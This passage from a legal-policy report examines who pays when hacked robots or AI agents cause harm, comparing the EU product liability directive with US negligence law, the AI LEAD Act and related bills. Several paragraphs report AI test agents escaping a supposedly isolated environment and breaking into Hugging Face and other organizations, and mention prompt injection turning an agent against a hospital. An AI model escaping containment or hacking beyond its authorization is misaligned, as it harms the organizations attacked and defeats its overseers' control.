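The new directive covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain. It doesn't cover a hospital that runs a delivery robot carelessly, so a patient suing the hospital has to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that the defendant had broken a relevant duty, the court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach led to the AI's harmful output. For providers of high-risk systems, those duties included the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

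This was close to what the expert group had suggested in 2019. But the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it did not foresee an agreement between the governments and the European Parliament. Some governments and business groups thought that the product liability directive and the AI Act made a third law unnecessary. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

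In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a July 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, Andrea Bertolini, a law professor in Pisa, criticizes the rules that remained. He doesn't want the Commission to revive its proposal unchanged, since claimants would still have to prove fault. He objects that the product liability directive still makes victims argue about defects and causation, often against several companies. He also expects member states to fill the gaps with different national rules. He recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, under which the victim could sue a single operator, who could then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

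This would be a large improvement for a patient injured by a hospital's delivery robot. If the robot's AI counted as high-risk, the patient would only have to show that the robot caused the injury. The hospital's insurer and the manufacturer could argue later about whether the cause was a misleading sign, a missing update or a broken sensor. They are better placed to do so because they have the experts and the records.

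There are also good reasons to leave the rules alone for now. No court has yet decided a case under the new directive, and no injury from an attack on an AI system has been confirmed, so nobody can show that the directive fails victims. Victims can still bring fault-based claims under national law. Strict liability might discourage a hospital from using a robot that prevents more injuries than it causes, especially if insurers can't estimate the risk of a mass attack. The Commission must evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and could propose changes then.

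Waiting for the evaluation will produce limited evidence. Member states have to publish final judgments only from their appeal courts and highest courts, so the evaluation could miss settlements and people who never sued because they couldn't prove their case. But Bertolini's proposal also has a gap, because it depends on the AI Act's high-risk class, which includes credit scoring but probably not most home robots. The resident with the broken hip would still have to prove, or persuade a court to presume, that her robot was defective.

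## Negligence and proposed liability rules in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's strict liability directive. Someone injured by a hacked machine usually sues under state law, for negligence, product liability or both. Negligence covers more defendants, because it applies to a hospital that runs a robot as well as to the robot's manufacturer.

### What the injured person must prove

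Suppose an intruder exploits a missing login check to take over a hospital's delivery robot and drives it into a patient. To win a negligence claim against the robot's maker, the patient must show that the maker owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would, and that this caused her injury. The duty is rarely in doubt when a company's own product creates a physical danger, but hacking makes the other two points harder to prove.

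Many courts use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a company is careless if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The maker in the earlier example of a mass attack would fail this test, because it could have prevented an average of £50,000 of harm a year for £20,000. In a real case nobody could measure the probability, so the lawyers would argue about what other companies do.

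Voluntary standards such as ETSI's can help show what reasonable care is, but a court can find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tug owners had to pay for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them. Similarly, a maker that left out a login check could not defend itself by pointing to competitors who did the same. An attack using a misleading sign is a harder case because no known defense reliably stops it. The jury would have to decide how much testing was enough after hearing experts from both sides.

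A company only has to guard against dangers it could reasonably foresee. Lawyers expect foreseeability to be the main issue in AI cases, according to *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of New York Times reporting. Each publicized attack makes the next one easier to foresee. AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) reports that Ryan Calo, a co-author of the study on whether tricking a robot is hacking, made this point about AI systems that attack others. He said the first developer of such a system could plead a lack of precedent, but later ones could not. The same reasoning applies to makers of robots that read signs, because researchers have now published several ways to mislead those robots.

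The maker may also argue that the intruder's crime was a "superseding cause", meaning a later event that relieves the maker of liability for its own carelessness. Courts generally reject this argument if the crime was the danger the defendant should have guarded against. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a landlord had cut back security while crime in the building was rising, and a court held the landlord responsible when an intruder attacked a tenant in the hallway. Similarly, a company that omitted a login check can hardly be excused because a stranger got in, since the check is meant to keep strangers out. The maker's argument is stronger if the attacker used a method nobody had thought of.

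Even a patient who wins her case in the United States may not recover all her losses. If she lost $100,000 and the jury put 70% of the blame on an intruder nobody could identify, in some states the maker would owe her only $30,000. Other states don't let a careless company reduce its share by blaming the criminal it should have kept out. Under the EU directive, the maker of a defective product owes the full amount whatever the intruder did.

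American procedure does give her one advantage over many European claimants. Once her case survives an early challenge, she can demand the maker's internal records, including the robot's logs and any warnings from engineers.

### Whether software counts as a product

Product liability can let an injured person recover damages without proving carelessness, but it applies only to products. A robot and the software inside it are clearly products. The law is less settled for software that people use online. *AI as a Product*, from the UIC Law Library, reports that the court in *Garcia v. Character.AI* let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developer. The court did not decide whether the chatbot was defective.

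Chatbot companies have also argued that the First Amendment protects their models' answers as speech, and that Section 230, a law shielding online platforms from liability for other people's content, covers them. These arguments might help a company whose chatbot recommended red ginseng after being attacked, but would do little to help the maker of a robot that knocked someone over.

The claimant must still show a defect. If she alleges a faulty design, many states require her to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. American "strict" liability therefore resembles negligence, because the court again asks what the maker could have done. The alternative design would obviously include the missing login check in that example, and would probably add a separate obstacle sensor in the case of a misleading sign, as in the European example.

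### What a risk of future hacking is worth

Owners of hackable cars have tried to recover money before anyone was hurt. In *Cahen v. Toyota*, they sued Toyota, Ford and General Motors because researchers had shown that outsiders could interfere with cars' computers. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2017. The owners hadn't alleged that anyone had hacked a car outside a controlled setting, and the court considered the risk of hacking too speculative to count as an injury.

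Jeep owners had a stronger case, because the remote takeover of a Jeep had led to a recall. In *Flynn v. FCA US*, they argued that they had paid too much for cars with a hidden flaw. In 2022, after almost seven years of litigation, another federal appeals court agreed that they had no right to sue in federal court, because they had not supported their overpayment claim with evidence when the companies challenged it.

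Owners can still argue that they overpaid if they can prove it, for instance with market research showing that informed buyers would have paid $200 less. Without such proof, they cannot recover in these courts for a risk of future hacking. A bystander has an even weaker claim before an attack, because she bought nothing and so cannot have overpaid. Liability therefore puts pressure on makers mainly because they expect to pay for later injuries.

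### When AI agents did the hacking

The recent American proposals mostly respond to a different problem. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves. The agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) dates Hugging Face's announcement to 16 July and OpenAI's admission to 21 July.

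OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents for a cybersecurity test, and some 700 of them took part in the break-in, according to testimony reported by Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three other organizations during tests. Meta and Google reported similar incidents, according to Tucker (2026) in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*. None of these accounts describes a physical injury.

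In these incidents, the AI carried out the attack without an outsider having corrupted it, whereas a hijacked robot has itself been attacked before it injures anyone. When an AI attacks on its own, its developer has no human intruder to blame, but prosecutors struggle to show that anyone intended the crime. A hijacking clearly involves a person who intended it, but the police may never find that person. Both problems arise if a stranger uses prompt injection to turn someone's agent against a hospital's computers.

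### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) ten months before the Hugging Face incident. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. A developer would be liable if the claimant proved that one of these caused the harm:

- a lack of reasonable care in the design
- a lack of reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings
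- a failure to match an express promise about the product
- a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

Liability for the last of these would be strict, so it would apply even if the developer had "exercised all possible care". The bill doesn't mention hacking, but a court could easily treat a well-known kind of attack as foreseeable misuse. The claimant would still have to prove proximate cause, and the developer could argue that the intruder broke the chain of causation.

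The defect must exist when the developer sells or distributes the product. A missing login check meets that requirement, but an AI system that keeps learning might become dangerous only when someone poisons its data a year later. The bill has no equivalent of the EU rule that makes a manufacturer liable for a lack of security updates.

A drafting problem makes it unclear which claims require proof of a reasonable alternative design. The bill requires this proof when the claimant alleges that a faulty design made the product "unreasonably dangerous". That phrase comes from the strict liability provision, but the requirement refers to the provision on reasonable care. If the requirement applied to both provisions, someone injured through a weakness that no developer knows how to fix might lose under either.

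Developers would also avoid strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", meaning a deliberate change by a deployer that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated. A deployer is anyone who "uses or operates" the system for their own purposes, which, read literally, could include a hacker who rewrites a robot's software. If the hacker got in through a flaw that researchers had already published, a developer relying on this defense would have to explain why it had not anticipated the intrusion and why the flaw played no part in the harm.

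The hospital would be liable under the bill if it substantially modified the robot or intentionally misused it, or if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. Ignoring an update would not count as modification or misuse, so the patient would have to bring a claim over it under state negligence law, which the bill mostly leaves in place.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. National Law Review makes the narrower objection that the bill would apply to harm that occurred before it became law. Retroactive strict liability seems unfair, because companies could not have priced in the risk or insured against it.

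The bill has made little progress. wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* lists no action after the bill was referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and in late August 2026 PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed its status as "introduced". If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The senators' push in September 2026

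On 30 September 2026, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he said that the makers should be responsible if a recklessly made product did serious damage, such as crashing a hospital emergency room. By the next day, he and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced a bill, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

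The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes its terms. An operator would face civil and criminal liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face both if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The rule for developers is fault-based because a developer could defend itself by showing that its safeguards were reasonable.

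The bill fits the Hugging Face incident well. It also seems to cover an agent that a stranger tricked into hacking someone else, if the developer's safeguards were poor. But it would not help the patient on crutches, because the robot that hit her did not hack anything.

Liu reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, wants Congress to consider making developers strictly liable if their agents hurt or kill people or damage critical infrastructure. Several Republican senators worried more about falling behind China. That concern is a reason to avoid expensive rules in general, but leaving a patient to pay her own hospital bill seems to make American robots more competitive only by making bystanders subsidize them.

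Other proposals are less developed. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft from March that would make developers and deployers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm. Its wording could cover both attacks on AI systems and attacks that use them. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan released a draft "CLAIM Act" in October to make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

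Senators have also discussed a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). If the secretary alone could enforce this duty, it might prevent some injuries but wouldn't compensate anyone. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the same draft would override state AI laws, which could affect the rules for frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois.

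### Treating advanced AI like dynamite

Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, thinks existing law offers a solution. American courts impose strict liability for "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, because a serious risk remains however careful everyone is. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI puts digital infrastructure at similar risk. The company hosting a model and the person using it might each be liable for the full harm from testing or using it. Their precautions would not be a defense, so juries would not have to decide what counts as careful AI research.

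Tucker quotes a software company's security chief who compares the AI developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison understates Porcaro's position, because American law generally holds a tiger's owner liable for harm the animal causes even if he locked the cage.

Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm, and the Hugging Face incident involved only data. A hacked robot fits the doctrine better because it can cause physical harm. One precedent suggests that a criminal's involvement need not end liability. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up a store of explosives to hide their theft, and Alaska's supreme court held that the companies responsible for the explosives were still strictly liable for the damage to nearby buildings.

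The doctrine has two other limits that Porcaro doesn't discuss. Courts usually require a highly significant risk, and they exclude activities in common use, which is why driving doesn't qualify. No injury from an attack on an AI system has been confirmed, and millions of homes have robot vacuums, so few courts would treat household robots like dynamite. The argument is more plausible for testing agents that can hack, which only a few companies do.

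The table compares three situations. In the last two, the AI is itself the target of an attack.

| Proposal | An agent hacks someone on its own | A stranger tricks an agent into hacking someone | A stranger hijacks a robot, which injures someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Yes, but strict liability is doubtful if the developer had not yet released the model | Yes, if a defect or lack of care caused the harm | Yes, on the same condition |
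| AI Agent Accountability Act | Yes, if safeguards were inadequate | Probably, on the same condition | No |
| Ultrahazardous activity | Only if courts extend the doctrine beyond physical harm | The same | Unlikely for robots in common use |

### An attack that reasonable care could not prevent

Negligence and strict liability differ most when the maker did everything that a court could expect. Suppose a company has 10,000 hospital robots that read signs. Even if the company takes every reasonable precaution, there is a 0.2% chance each year of a mass attack that would cause $20 million in injuries. The average loss is $40,000 a year, or $4 per robot.

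Under negligence, the patients and their health insurers bear that loss. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* questions whether negligence is adequate when reasonable care can't remove the risk to third parties. Full strict liability would shift the loss to the company. Patients without good insurance would gain the most, because a company can spread the cost over thousands of sales and an injured person can't.

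The rules also affect which robots the company sells. Suppose each sign-reading robot earns the company $3 a year more than a simple one that follows a line on the floor and can't be misled this way. Under negligence, the company sells the sign-reading robot and earns an extra $30,000 a year, while patients lose $40,000. Under strict liability, each sign-reading robot would earn the company $1 a year less than the simple one, so it sells the simple one. If the sign-reading robot earned $6 more before liability, the company would sell it under either rule, and strict liability would change only who pays for the patients' losses.

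Strict liability also gives a company more reason to invent a better defense than negligence does, because a court applying negligence can't fault the company for lacking a defense that didn't exist. The main drawback of strict liability is that a company might withdraw a robot that prevents more injuries than attacks on it cause, since the benefits may go partly to people who don't pay for the robot, such as patients who avoid a fall.

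This comparison assumes liability without proof of a defect, which goes further than the AI LEAD Act. If the Act's requirement of an alternative design applied to strict liability claims, and no better design existed, the patients would bear the loss, as they do under negligence.

### Compulsory insurance

Strict liability has less effect on a company that can't pay the full damages. If the robot maker had only $5 million, a $20 million attack would bankrupt it, and patients would recover only a quarter of their losses. The company would also expect to pay $1 per robot per year instead of $4, so it would go back to selling the sign-reading model.

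Compulsory insurance would fix this if the cover were large enough. The insurer would charge for the whole risk, and might offer a lower premium to a maker that added an independent sensor or let outsiders test its servers.

The premium would be hard to set because there is no record of injuries. One insurer might put the yearly chance of a mass attack at 0.05% and another at 1%, so their estimates of the average yearly loss would be $10,000 and $200,000. A single attack could also hit every robot an insurer covers, whereas car crashes are mostly independent. Insurers might refuse to cover hacking, and compulsory insurance would then stop small companies from selling robots.

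Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Reactor operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a large accident, and in return the law caps their total liability. A pool could work for robot makers too, but a cap would shift part of the largest losses back to victims or taxpayers. For now, compulsory insurance makes the most sense for heavy machines that work near the public, in amounts insurers are willing to cover.

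### A safe harbor for companies that meet a standard

A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions. Ohio has had one since 2018, which gives a company a defense to some data-breach lawsuits if its security program reasonably follows a recognized framework, such as NIST's. Companies then have a reason to adopt a voluntary standard and know in advance how much security is enough.

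Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would offer AI developers protection from lawsuits in return for disclosure rather than security. According to PYMNTS, the bill covers AI that licensed professionals use, and developers would have to publish a model card and key design specifications. The professionals would remain liable for their own mistakes. The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits* (2025) reports that the bill excludes self-driving vehicles and developers who act recklessly.

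If hidden text in a scan made such a system miss a tumor, the patient might have to sue the radiologist, who could not see the text and did not build the model. The published documents might warn the radiologist that such attacks are possible, but the developer would not have to make the attacks harder to carry out.

A safe harbor based on a security standard would be better, but victims would still bear the loss from any attack the standard did not cover. There could be many such attacks, because standards for AI are behind schedule and attackers adapt quickly. A company would also have little reason to do more than the standard required, even after learning of a new danger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he opposes the "liability exemption" that he says AI companies want.

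The AI LEAD Act would let courts consider compliance with safety rules without treating it as a complete defense. Legislators could reward compliance more by protecting companies that meet a good standard from punitive damages, which punish serious misconduct, while still requiring them to pay for the injury.
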